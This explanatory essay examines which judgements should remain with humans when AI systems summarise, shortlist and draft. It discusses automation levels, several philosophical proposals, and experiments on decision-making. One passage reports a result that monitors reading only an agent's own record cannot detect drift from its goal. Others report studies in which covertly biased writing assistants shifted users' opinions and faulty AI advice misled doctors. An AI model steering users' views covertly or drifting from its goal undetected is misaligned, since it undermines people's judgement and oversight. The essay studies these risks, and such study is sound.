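# Which decisions should remain with humans when AI drafts and organises information

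## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI systems now do much of the work that leads up to a decision. They summarise documents, sort evidence, draft letters and propose options, and the person who asked for help approves, edits or ignores the result. Many people who welcome this still think humans should make certain judgements. They disagree about which ones, and they give quite different kinds of reasons.

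Suppose a scholarship committee has 200 applications to review. An AI system summarises each application, proposes a shortlist and drafts the award letters. The committee members discuss the shortlist, pick the winners and sign the letters. Which of these steps may the committee hand over to the AI system?

Few people would mind about the letters. The shortlist is more troubling, since an applicant left off it may have been rejected without any committee member reading anything she wrote. The summaries are also a concern, though a less obvious one, because they may be all the committee learns about most applicants.

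### The four stages of automation

Engineers had to answer a similar question for cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for choosing which system functions to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four stages, based on a simplified picture of how people take in information and act on it.

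Information acquisition is gathering and registering raw material. In the scholarship case, that means collecting the forms, transcripts and references and copying marks and dates into one file. Information analysis is working out what the material shows, which includes the summaries and any score or comparison the AI system builds on them. Decision selection is choosing among the options, which includes both the shortlist and the committee's final vote. Action implementation is carrying out the choice, here by writing and sending the letters.

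A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the decision stage, Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-point scale based on work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 3 it narrows the options to a few, at level 4 it recommends one, at level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 10 it acts without human input. A proposed shortlist is only level 3, but if nobody opens the other files, the applicants left off the list are rejected regardless of what the committee discusses.

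The framework lets the committee decide how much to automate at each stage, instead of being for or against AI as a whole. It can automate the gathering completely, the analysis in part and the selection not at all. Researchers can also move the automation from one stage to another and measure how people's choices change. The framework comes with a warning that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A committee that reads summaries instead of applications has to check information that it previously had to find for itself.

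The framework leaves open whether a committee should keep some steps even when automating them would work well. Parasuraman and colleagues assess a design first by its effects on human performance, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. These criteria all concern how well the job gets done. A system could meet every one of them, and a rejected applicant could still complain that no human had considered her. An engineer cannot measure whether that complaint is justified.

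### Preparation, decision and judgement

Preparation means gathering, sorting and summarising information, drafting text, and listing options before a decision. A decision is the act of settling on one option. Judgement means forming a view on what is true, good or fitting when no rule settles the case.

Decision and judgement often go together, but either can occur alone. If a scholarship committee gives an award to everyone with an average above 90, it makes a decision with hardly any judgement, since a spreadsheet could apply the rule. A committee member who reads an essay and comes to believe that the applicant is telling the truth has made a judgement but has not yet decided anything.

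Preparation also requires judgement, and this causes most of the trouble. Suppose one applicant's marks fell in her last year of school, while she was nursing her father. No rule settles whether the fall counts against her. Whoever writes the summary has to take some view, if only in choosing whether to mention her father. So a committee could not yet follow the instruction "leave the preparation to the AI and the judgement to the people".

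Some definitions of a decision require a responsible agent. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) treats a decision as an action that such an agent takes at a particular time and place, and treats the tasks that feed into it as input rather than as part of the decision. On that definition, an AI system's shortlist cannot be a decision unless the system is itself a responsible agent. People disagree about whether a machine may decide, and this definition settles the question by stipulation. The broader definition, on which a decision is whatever act settles the matter, leaves it open. The broader definition also deals better with a difficulty the same paper raises, that a preparatory decision can make a later decision unavoidable and so be the original cause of the outcome.

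### Three kinds of reason

A competence reason for keeping a judgement with humans is that AI would make that judgement less well than a human would. For example, if the AI system misreads references from schools where teachers praise sparingly, and ranks their pupils too low, the committee should read those references itself.

A standing reason for keeping a decision with humans depends on who makes the decision, so it holds even if AI would judge equally well or better. Suppose the alumni who fund the scholarship elected the committee to award it. Software might pick better winners, but the alumni didn't elect it to make that choice.

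A formation reason for leaving a decision with a human is that making the judgement develops or maintains the person who makes it. A young teacher who joins the committee and reads the applications every year learns to tell a polished essay from a thoughtful one, and she uses that skill in her classroom. If she read only summaries, she would save time but would not learn this.

One way to tell the three reasons apart is to ask whether each would still hold if an AI system never judged worse than the committee. A competence reason would not, because it depends on the committee judging better than the system. Competence reasons therefore weaken automatically as AI improves, even if nobody changes their mind about what matters. The other two reasons don't depend on how well the system judges. The alumni elected these people however good the system is, and what the teacher gets from her reading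 depends on how reading affects her.

Standing and formation reasons can still be outweighed. When *a* is greater than *h*, a committee that keeps the judgement for itself makes worse awards, by the difference between the two. As AI improves, that difference grows, and people may come to find it too large to accept. A test score alone can defeat a competence reason, but to set aside a standing or formation reason, people would have to argue their case by weighing the alumni's wishes against the students who would have done better under the machine.

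Formation reasons also have a weakness. If the teacher's skill is useful only for picking scholarship winners, a sufficiently good AI system makes the skill redundant and removes the reason to cultivate it. The reason survives if she needs the skill elsewhere, or if having it is part of being a good teacher or a thoughtful adult.

People seldom state which kind of reason they have in mind. The Catholic Herald's *Archbishop Martin warns humans cannot be reduced to data at AI conference* (2026) reports that Eamon Martin, the Archbishop of Armagh, warned that AI must not displace the human capacities for judgement, freedom and responsibility. If the fear is that these capacities will weaken from disuse, it is a formation reason. If the fear is that AI will make judgements that a person should make, it is a standing reason. Both concerns would remain even if AI made no mistakes, so showing that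 the systems have become very accurate would not answer either one.

### Weizenbaum's objection

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave an early statement of the problem in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). At MIT in the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who lets the patient do most of the talking. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, ranked them, and used simple rules to turn the sentence into a reply, usually a question. For instance, "everybody" ranked above "I" and could produce the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly pretend to know almost nothing about the world. Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* (2023) that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people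 became involved with the program.

Some psychiatrists then suggested using such programs with real patients. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes a comparison Weizenbaum used to consider the idea. He thought keeping an aircraft on course was an appropriate job for an automatic pilot. A computer could also interview people applying to an outpatient clinic and write up their psychiatric profiles, with charts and commentary, but he wrote that the feasibility of this task does not settle whether it is appropriate to hand it over.

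The clinic machine only gathers and analyses information, and a psychiatrist could still choose the treatment. Weizenbaum would still have objected, because he wanted computers kept out of every human function that involves respect, understanding and love between people, and he counted hearing out a patient as one. Anyone who wants to reserve only the final decision for humans has to address cases like this, where the objection is to handing over the preparation.

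Weizenbaum separates decisions that people reach by calculation from those they reach by judgement, and calls the first deciding and the second choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his book, explains that he sees deciding as a computational activity, which a programmer can ultimately write down, while choice is the product of judgement and takes in things that are not mathematical, such as emotion. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* uses the terms nearly the other way round, with choosing as the more primitive act.

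He was much clearer about calculation than about judgement. In a sympathetic review, *Wisdom and Machines*, Angus (1979) complained that the book appeals to a reason beyond calculation without giving it any content, which makes the appeal "an empty faith in an undefined other". The complaint is fair, because if judgement is defined as whatever computers do not do, then the claim that computers lack judgement is true by definition, and a committee learns nothing about its shortlist from it.

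*Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) describes wisdom by the problems that call for it. These are problems where the values at stake cannot be measured on one scale, where the outcome changes what the person wants, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them non-arbitrary probabilities, or where small differences at the start make the result unpredictable. The scholarship decision has at least two of these features. Hardship and academic promise have no common unit, and nobody can list everything a given 18-year-old might go on to do.

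The same paper treats wisdom in machines as something to build, as its title shows. This bears on Weizenbaum's best-known conclusion, quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), that nobody should yet give computers a task that calls for wisdom, because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". The word "now" makes this a competence reason. It was a strong one in 1976, when a program that rearranged its user's sentences could pass for a therapist, but it has to be checked again with each generation of machines.

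In late 2026, AI systems can carry out every step of the scholarship case. They can read all 200 applications, compare them against written criteria, propose a ranking with reasons, revise it after an objection, and write the letters. AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without a new instruction for each one, can also send the letters. Arguments that assume AI cannot summarise, compare or argue are therefore out of date. AI systems still make mistakes, though, and their judgement has to be tested against a good committee's task by task.

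Weizenbaum also gave standing reasons, which do not depend on the date. In the same passage he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements and may sometimes get them right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Elsewhere he writes that some acts of thought are for humans alone, however intelligent machines become. In support, he points out that people know some things only through having a human body, and others only through having been treated as human beings by other people.

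This may not be enough. If the missing knowledge leads to worse judgements, the argument is about competence, and better results would answer it. If it makes no difference to the results, Weizenbaum needs to explain why the basis of a judgement matters. He compares computers making such judgements to a sophisticated way of flipping coins, and a judge who reached the right verdict by tossing a coin would have wronged the defendant. But that is because the coin has no connection with the facts of the case. An AI system that ranks an applicant highly because of her marks, essay and circumstances is using the same facts that the committee would use.

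Weizenbaum makes a stronger argument in a 1972 passage that Berry also quotes. He feared that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", and that there would then be no basis for challenging it. This problem would remain even if every output were correct. For example, a rejected applicant who was accurately told that the ranking was sound would still have nobody to argue with.

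## Three proposals for separating assistance from judgement

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system to summarise a day of testimony, and the summary calls one witness "evasive". She asked for assistance but also received a judgement of the witness. Three recent proposals try to separate the two. One does so by the kind of output the system produces, another by how a person uses the system, and the third by who has authority over the system's goal.

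### Descriptive and evaluative outputs

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2020) argues that people keep control over machines by limiting what the machines decide. He thinks other writers should have started by asking which decisions to give a machine. They had mostly asked where in the process to place a human, whether the machine can produce explanations for its decisions, or whether engineers could build moral reasoning into it.

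He sorts a machine's outputs into three kinds, using the example of software that labels images. "Man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptive labels. "Bad" is a thin evaluative term, because it expresses a judgement of the man without describing his appearance or behaviour. "Suspicious" is a thick evaluative term, because it does both. The descriptive part might be that a man in a ski mask is loitering alone and biting his fingernails, and the evaluative part is that this is bad.

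Under Robbins's rule, the software may label the man "loitering" and "solitary", and a human decides whether he is suspicious. For the lawyer, the system could report that the witness answered "I don't recall" to seven of twelve questions about a contract, and the lawyer would decide whether that was evasion.

One of his arguments concerns accountability. Suppose the residents of a white neighbourhood keep calling the police about a "suspicious" man. The police will probably confront him, and he will learn that people who look like him are unwelcome there. If the residents called him suspicious only because he is black, they have harmed him without justification and should answer for it. Nobody can hold a camera to account in the same way, which is a lasting reason to leave the judgement to people.

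Robbins also worries about who controls the meaning of "suspicious". In any community, people argue about which behaviour should count. If software applies the label on grounds nobody can inspect, people lose control over which facts justify it, as well as over the individual cases.

Robbins's third argument is about whether a machine's outputs can be checked. In *What Machine's Shouldn't Do* (2022), the abstract of a talk, he would restrict machines to decisions that need no justifying explanation and that someone could in principle prove effective. In a later article, *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), he argues that evaluative outputs fail the second condition. A person can check the label "loitering" by watching the footage, but no footage settles whether "suspicious" was correct, so nobody can say how often the machine gets it right.

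Researchers do test evaluative outputs, though. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared six language models' assessments of news outlets with expert ratings, and the models often matched the experts. Robbins could reply that this measures only agreement with experts, who can be wrong about a newspaper. But that doubt applies to human raters too. If nobody can check whether an evaluation is correct, nobody can show that humans evaluate better than machines, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

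Robbins's further argument does distinguish them. People assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and he holds that contemporary AI cannot provide these. Language models now generate reasons for a rating when a user asks, but Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on word associations and statistical regularities instead of applying criteria to the case. If so, the reasons a model generates may not be the ones that produced its rating.

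This matters less when the user can check the reasons. If the system describes the witness as evasive and cites seven answers, the lawyer can read them and decide whether they support that description, regardless of how the model produced it. A colleague who has only the summary can't check the description against the answers.

### Judgement and epistemic control

In *What does "delegation" mean in LLM use*, Rainer Mühlhoff (2026), a philosopher at Osnabrück University, classifies uses of large language models by how much judgement the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user keeps, meaning control over the body of knowledge that the answer rests on. He applies these two measures to particular prompts and workflows because a category like "AI in education" covers uses that differ greatly in what the user delegates.

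How much judgement a person delegates does not determine how well they can check the result. A scholarship committee member who reads all 200 applications and then asks a model to rank them delegates a lot of judgement, but she knows the material well enough to notice a bad ranking. Another member who asks the model how many pupils a school has, without giving it any documents, delegates almost no judgement but does not know where the number came from.

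Mühlhoff treats prompts as "delegation artifacts", meaning that they show how a user has divided the work with the system. The committee could type "Which of these essays mention a job?" and "Which of these applicants is most deserving?" into the same text box and get similar-looking lists. Anyone who later read the prompts could see that the committee had delegated far more with the second question than with the first.

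His main claim is that language models should remain tools. The user has to keep control over the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Without these conditions, delegation may become what he calls moral abdication.

He develops the claim through two case studies, on automated grading in schools and contract termination by public administrations. In both, he argues, the interface and the way the institution presents the system can hide how much judgement people have delegated. A teacher who sees a proposed mark next to an "accept" button may well feel that she is doing the marking.

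The designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) mostly held a similar view. They found language models acceptable as tools if a human reviewed the output and was responsible for the decision. "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine", one software engineer said. Mühlhoff's case studies suggest that feeling this way is a poor test of whether a person is really deciding, because the teacher with the "accept" button also feels that they are.

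His conditions are harder to apply than Robbins's rule. No user of a general-purpose language model controls everything it learned in training, so on a strict reading almost no use would qualify. On a looser reading, the user need only have chosen the documents and be able to consult them. Independent judgement also comes in degrees, and a teacher who changes one mark in thirty has exercised some.

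### Authority over the goal

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, would allow people to delegate far more. They ask how anyone can tell whether an AI agent carrying out a long chain of tasks is still pursuing the goal that people gave it. They use "principal" for the person or institution with authority to set and revise that goal, and "anchor" for a point where information or judgement enters the system from outside.

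Li and colleagues' central result is that a monitor can't reliably detect whether a system has drifted from its goal by reading only the system's own record, if a run that drifted can leave the same record as one that didn't. The record contains everything the system can read, including its inputs, outputs and logs. The monitor has to give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography, where references to a real paper and an invented one can look identical, and only a search of the literature will tell them apart.

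The lawyer's summary raises the same difficulty. A witness could be summarised as "evasive" whether she dodged the questions or misunderstood them, and neither a person nor a program can tell which from the summary alone. A program that searched the transcript could supply the missing information, so the result shows that outside information is needed but leaves open whether a human has to provide it. Li and colleagues accept this, and would let engineers automate any check they have validated.

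They also work out how far apart the checks can be. Let *p* be the lowest probability that the system completes a step correctly, given that the earlier steps were correct. Then the chance that *L* steps in a row are all correct is at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times. If that chance has to reach a target τ, the longest permissible run is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Suppose an AI system summarises each scholarship application correctly with a probability of 0.95, and the committee wants at least an even chance that a batch contains no errors. The formula allows batches of 13, so 200 applications need 16 checks. At a probability of 0.99 the batches grow to 68 and three checks are enough. The case for frequent checking is therefore a competence reason.

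Authority over the goal doesn't depend on *p*. Li and colleagues sort tasks into five tiers, and one task can belong to several. The first tier covers work that a machine can verify, such as proof checking; the second, work that people can audit by sampling, such as sorting content; and the third, long open-ended work, such as autonomous driving. In these three tiers, designers mainly have to decide where to put the checks. The fourth covers setting goals, such as designing a curriculum, where AI may analyse and advise but the principal decides. The fifth covers decisions such as medical sign-off and court judgments, where the rules may require an accountable person to sign. The signature is a safeguard only if the signer has the evidence, the time and the power to refuse.

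Calling human judgement "ineliminable" makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. Li and colleagues consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they define the principal as a person or an institution. Human authority over the goal follows almost automatically from these two premises. They also cite a result from mathematical logic: a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so someone has to accept its consistency as a new assumption. This result doesn't show that people have an ability machines lack, and they acknowledge in the supplement that this would need a separate argument.

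The framework also does not cover whether the principal's standard is legitimate, which Li and colleagues write that society has to judge. A committee with authority over the award could therefore adopt an unfair standard, have an AI system apply it faithfully, and still satisfy the framework.

### Four test cases

The criteria agree on easy tasks and disagree on harder ones. The table applies each of them to four examples.

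| May the AI system do this? | Robbins | Mühlhoff | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a witness "evasive" in a summary | No, because the term is thick | Yes, if the lawyer can consult the testimony and forms her own view | Yes, if someone checks the summary against the testimony |
| Correct spelling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank items by a rule the user wrote | Yes, if the rule uses only descriptive terms | Yes, if the user can check the material and defend the result | Yes, if the user has authority to set the rule |
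| Draft a condolence letter | No, where the draft praises or evaluates | Yes, if the sender knows what is true and stands behind the words | Yes, because the sender sets the purpose and approves the result |

Robbins and Mühlhoff disagree most clearly about the witness when the lawyer attended the hearing herself. Robbins would still remove "evasive" from the summary, but Mühlhoff would have less reason to, since the lawyer knows the testimony and can defend her own view of it. If she passes the summary to a colleague who wasn't there, Mühlhoff's conditions also favour removing the word. The colleague can reason from "seven of twelve questions", but "evasive" gives him only a conclusion. Robbins's rule therefore works well for documents whose readers don't know the material, even if it is too strict for those who do.

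Even "misspelt" is an evaluative word, since it means that someone has failed to meet a standard. Robbins can allow the correction because a dictionary has already set the standard, and the software only compares the letters with the dictionary's. The purpose of the task also matters. If a witness misspelt her own employer's name in a written statement, the error may be a clue that somebody else wrote the statement, and correcting it would destroy the clue. Li and colleagues deal with this best, because they judge each step by the goal it serves.

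Whether a ranking involves judgement depends on the rule behind it. Sorting applicants by promise does, for example, while sorting them by household income is descriptive. ProPublica reported on a case where the rule was much less clear. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wrote a prompt for a language model that labelled some contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) "munchable". He acknowledged flaws in what he had built and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that no contract was ended without human review. But many people at the department said they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

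Robbins would object that calling a contract "munchable" is a judgement on it. Mühlhoff's criterion would require the reviewers to know the contracts and be able to justify each cancellation. Li and colleagues would ask whether anyone with the proper authority had decided what makes a contract dispensable. A user who writes the rule can still fail all three criteria.

The criteria miss what troubles many people about the condolence letter. Suppose the sender gives the system her own memories of the dead man, reads the draft carefully and means every word. The letter then meets Mühlhoff's conditions and those of Li and colleagues, and Robbins could object only to phrases such as "a kind man". *Outsourcing thinking* (2026), a blog post, quotes the writer Masley's list of situations in which it is bad to hand over one's thinking, including when the thinking is "an expression of care and presence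 for someone else". On that view, the half-hour the sender spends looking for words is part of what she gives the widow, and a better-worded letter doesn't make up for losing that effort. This is a lasting reason to keep preparation human, like Weizenbaum's objection to the clinic interview.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people give up control in conversations with language models, combines two of these tests. Its coding scheme accepts AI help with work emails and reports when the product is "not value-laden" and the user makes the substantive decisions about content. The sender's careful editing would not meet that standard, because a condolence letter is value-laden.

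### Facts and values in ordinary description

Robbins's rule requires telling descriptions from evaluations, but ordinary language often mixes them. In his own example, saying that a man is loitering outside a shop implies that he has no good reason to be there. A man waiting for a bus outside the same shop isn't loitering. "Refused to answer" and "did not answer" may describe the same silence, but "refused" suggests defiance.

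Robbins could replace "loitering" with "stood by the door for forty minutes", but the description in a thick word can't always be separated so easily from the judgement. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Robbins cites on the distinction, doubted that people could apply such a word by following its descriptive part alone. To know which new cases count as cruel, a person has to understand what concerns people about cruelty. She can't work out from a list of past examples whether a certain joke is cruel.

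A defender of Robbins can reply that the rule doesn't need a perfect boundary. Robbins wants descriptive outputs because people can verify them, so he could rank words by how much people with different values would agree on them after watching the same footage. "Forty minutes" would rank near the top, then "loitering", then "suspicious". When the consequences are serious, the machine could use only words near the top.

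This repair is reasonable, but it changes the rule. Almost everyone would agree that torturing a cat for fun is cruel, so a machine could use that thick term and pass the test. Someone also has to decide how much agreement is enough for a police camera or a scholarship summary, and that decision is itself an evaluation. The distinction between thick and descriptive terms still helps a reader notice when the machine has drawn a conclusion for her in a summary, but it doesn't by itself determine which conclusions the machine may draw.

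The choice of which facts to report can also mislead readers. A summary might say, "The witness paused for nine seconds, looked at her lawyer and said she did not recall." Every word passes Robbins's test, but if the summary leaves out that she was speaking through an interpreter, most readers will still decide that she was evasive.

The lawyer could write a rule for the selection, for example that the system must report every pause of more than five seconds and every use of an interpreter, for all the witnesses. She would then be choosing the facts herself and treating the witnesses alike, but she can't foresee everything that will matter, such as a witness having learned of a death that morning.

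She could also keep the transcript at hand, in line with Mühlhoff's condition of epistemic control, and read the full testimony of three of the twenty witnesses. This is the sort of outside check Li and colleagues have in mind, and it would give her a rough idea of how often the summaries leave out something important. She still wouldn't know what the other seventeen summaries leave out, so she should read the full testimony of any witness on whom the case depends.

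### Fixing the standard in advance

People sometimes knowingly delegate an evaluation by deciding beforehand what it will mean. If a teacher writes a marking scheme and software applies it, a "good" essay is one that meets her scheme. She has made the value judgement, and the software only checks each essay against it. Robbins has trouble rejecting this, since a dictionary does the same job for spelling. Li and colleagues think delegation ought to work this way.

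Having people set the standard and AI apply it works well when the standard needs no interpretation, as with an average above 90. It is harder with essays. In *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht*, a reply to criticism of his tests of commercial marking tools, Mühlhoff (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly entered identical texts under unchanged criteria, the marks differed by as much as 24 percentage points on FelloFish and 35 on Edaira, so the written criteria had not fixed the standard in any useful sense.

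Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, found that the tools tended to rate revisions that copied the software's suggested wording higher than independent revisions with equivalent content. A teacher who relied on such a tool could reward pupils for copying, even though her marking scheme never called for it. Mühlhoff and Quägwer conclude that these tools are suitable at most as support under critical human supervision.

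These are faults in particular products that better software could remove, and teachers are inconsistent too. But even a perfectly consistent tool would have to settle whatever the marking scheme leaves open, such as whether a "well-organised" essay may put its conclusion first. It would settle this the same way for every pupil, and the teacher might never notice there was a choice. If she reads a sample of marked essays and adds rules where she disagrees, the standard gradually becomes her own.

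She also has to decide whether to use a standard at all. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use language models as judges, has users specify what they are trying to evaluate and what counts as desirable behaviour. Users then consider whether anyone should evaluate the concept in the first place. A scholarship committee could carefully define "deserving" and still be wrong to score 18-year-olds on it, however accurately it applied the definition.

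Finally, the committee might ask an AI system to propose the criteria, find them sensible and adopt them. Under the framework of Li and colleagues, the committee has kept its authority because it could have refused. Robbins would say that it has let a machine decide which facts make an applicant deserving. *The decision no one authored* describes the general problem that a person may be able to override a system, be encouraged to use that power and answer for the result, yet never make a judgement about the values the decision depends on.

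Li and colleagues could answer that laws written by civil servants still belong to the legislators who pass them. That is a good answer if the committee weighed the criteria and considered alternatives. If the members only read down the list and found nothing to object to, the system chose the standard, even though every member signed it.

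## When a prepared draft has already made the decision

Two judges each sign a ruling that an AI system drafted, and the two rulings look the same. Only the first judge decided the case, because she had read the file the night before and formed a view, which the draft matched. The second judge read only the draft and signed it because he thought it was well argued.

### Nominal and real decisions

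A person who signs a draft makes a real decision if she could have decided otherwise, and would have done so if she had found reasons of her own. Her decision is nominal if she would have signed a different draft just as readily. The judge who read the file made a real decision even though she changed nothing.

The difference is what each judge would have done if the system had drafted a ruling for the other side. The first would have sent it back, but the second might have found it well argued too, in which case the system's draft determined the outcome.

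The definition has two parts, and a decision can fail either. An official may see that the system's proposal is wrong and still sign it because their manager disciplines anyone who departs from its proposals. A judge who is free to refuse a proposal but has no time to open the file won't see that anything is wrong. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, says an executive approving a plan needs both access to the relevant uncertainties and an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action.

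Most decisions are partly real and partly nominal. The second judge would probably have noticed if the draft had named the wrong defendant, but not if it had left out a precedent. People can also make the real decision long before anyone signs. Hill's example is an executive who approves the thresholds for an automated process and then leaves it to run. Similarly, a scholarship committee that gives an award to everyone with an average above 90 makes its real decision when it adopts that rule, not when it signs the letters.

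### How preparation narrows the choice

Suppose the committee has to choose five winners from its 200 applicants. There are 2,535,650,040 possible sets of five. If an AI system first draws up a shortlist of 20 and the committee chooses only from that list, 15,504 sets remain.

Information theory has a unit for how much choosing this involves. One bit is the amount of choosing that cuts the possibilities in half, so picking one option from *N* equally likely ones takes log₂ *N* bits:

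log₂ 2,535,650,040 ≈ 31.2 bits for the whole choice

log₂ 15,504 ≈ 13.9 bits for the choice from the shortlist

The shortlist has therefore settled about 17.3 of the 31.2 bits, or 55% of the choice, before the committee meets. A shortlist of 100 would settle about 16%, but the committee would have five times as many files to read.

The calculation assumes that all sets of winners start out equally likely, which is never quite true. If 150 of the applicants fall below a published minimum mark, only 50 people are really competing, and choosing the winners from them takes only 21.0 bits. The shortlist of 20 then settles 7.1 of those bits, about a third. If the committee would have picked the same 20 itself, the shortlist has changed nothing, but the members can't find that out without reading some of the other files.

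The 55% figure is the same whether the shortlist is good or bad. A more accurate system gives the committee better candidates but no larger share of the choice. That matters most when people have a lasting reason to make the choice themselves, as the elected committee does.

Preparation can narrow the choice further without removing anyone. If the system ranks the 20 and the committee takes the first five, the system has made the whole choice. Defaults work similarly. If the system has already drafted award letters to its top five, the committee can keep them with no effort, but replacing one takes a new letter and probably an argument. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which the order of options and the choice of default changed what people did.

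A draft's wording can also affect the decision, even when every word is accurate. "Worked fifteen hours a week in a shop" and "took part in few school activities" could describe the same applicant's final year.

Caveats are the easiest part of a text to lose, because there is a good reason to cut them each time a person or program shortens it. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". In his example, the original finding, held with moderate confidence, is that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. By the time the finding reaches the executive, it has become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal".

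The same thing could happen to the applicant who nursed her father. Her referee writes that her marks fell in her last year, probably because of her father's illness, though he hasn't asked her. The AI summary mentions falling marks, "possibly for family reasons". The note beside her name on the ranked list is "declining marks", though nobody made a mistake that a colleague would have noticed.

Hill distinguishes the loss of caveats from shortening, because a one-page document can keep the doubts that matter and they can be hard to find in a hundred pages. His article is a theory built from existing research, so it explains how caveats could disappear but doesn't estimate how often they do.

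### Drafts that change what people think

To really decide something, a person also needs their own reasons. A draft can interfere with this by supplying the reasons, so that the person sincerely agrees with it when they approve it.

To study this, Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write at least five sentences in reply to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. The others used a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour either the view that social media is good for society or the view that it is bad. Afterwards, all participants answered a survey about their own opinions, and 500 other people assessed what they had written.

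The assistant's position affected both the writing and the survey answers. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's position. The researchers deliberately made the bias strong to learn whether such an effect was possible.

Jakesch and Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, extended this work with other colleagues in two experiments with a total of 2,582 people, published in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in schools. If a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased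 suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Half a point would move someone a quarter of the way from "not sure" to a firm yes. That is a modest shift for one person, but it could be enough to change the decision of an evenly split committee.

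*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, a preprint of the same experiments, reports that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so these people were probably not just persuaded by good arguments. Warning people about the bias before or after the writing task did not reduce the shift, so an instruction to "treat the draft with caution" is unlikely to be enough. The surveys followed the writing task, though, and the shift may fade in a week.

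*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write alone search their memories for something to say, while people with an assistant tend to evaluate and elaborate on what it suggests. A committee member who starts from a draft verdict may therefore never ask herself what she would have noticed in the applicant's essay without it.

Most people now use AI by asking for a whole text and then correcting it. None of the persuasion experiments resembles this, but *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) comes closer. Researchers asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political propositions each. They gave each writer's rating, bullet points or paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote a new paragraph expressing that opinion. The writers then had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected what they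 thought.

People edited the model's paragraphs only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. Leaving a paragraph alone can mean that it was right. But when the model had only a rating of how strongly the writer agreed with the proposition, it had to supply the reasons itself, and people still edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs. Some of them probably endorsed reasons they would not have given.

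Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the idea began with him. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* suggests that this helps only up to a point. Participants judged whether an array of twelve faces was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI system's answer, without knowing that the system was biased, and were allowed to change their own. They did so about 33% of the time when the system disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Still, they kept their own answer in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Committee members who each name five winners before seeing the shortlist would at least know when they were changing their minds.

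### Faulty advice and trained doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. When this happens, a person's opinions may not change, but she fails to use what she knows.

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the doctors received recommendations that were free of errors, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

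*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician.

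The average understates the effect because half of the cases in the faulty group contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three that did contain errors was about 28 points.

But the trial had no group of doctors working without AI, so some of the gap may exist because good advice helped one group, rather than because bad advice misled the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes better evidence that bad advice does harm. In an earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals, participants were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none.

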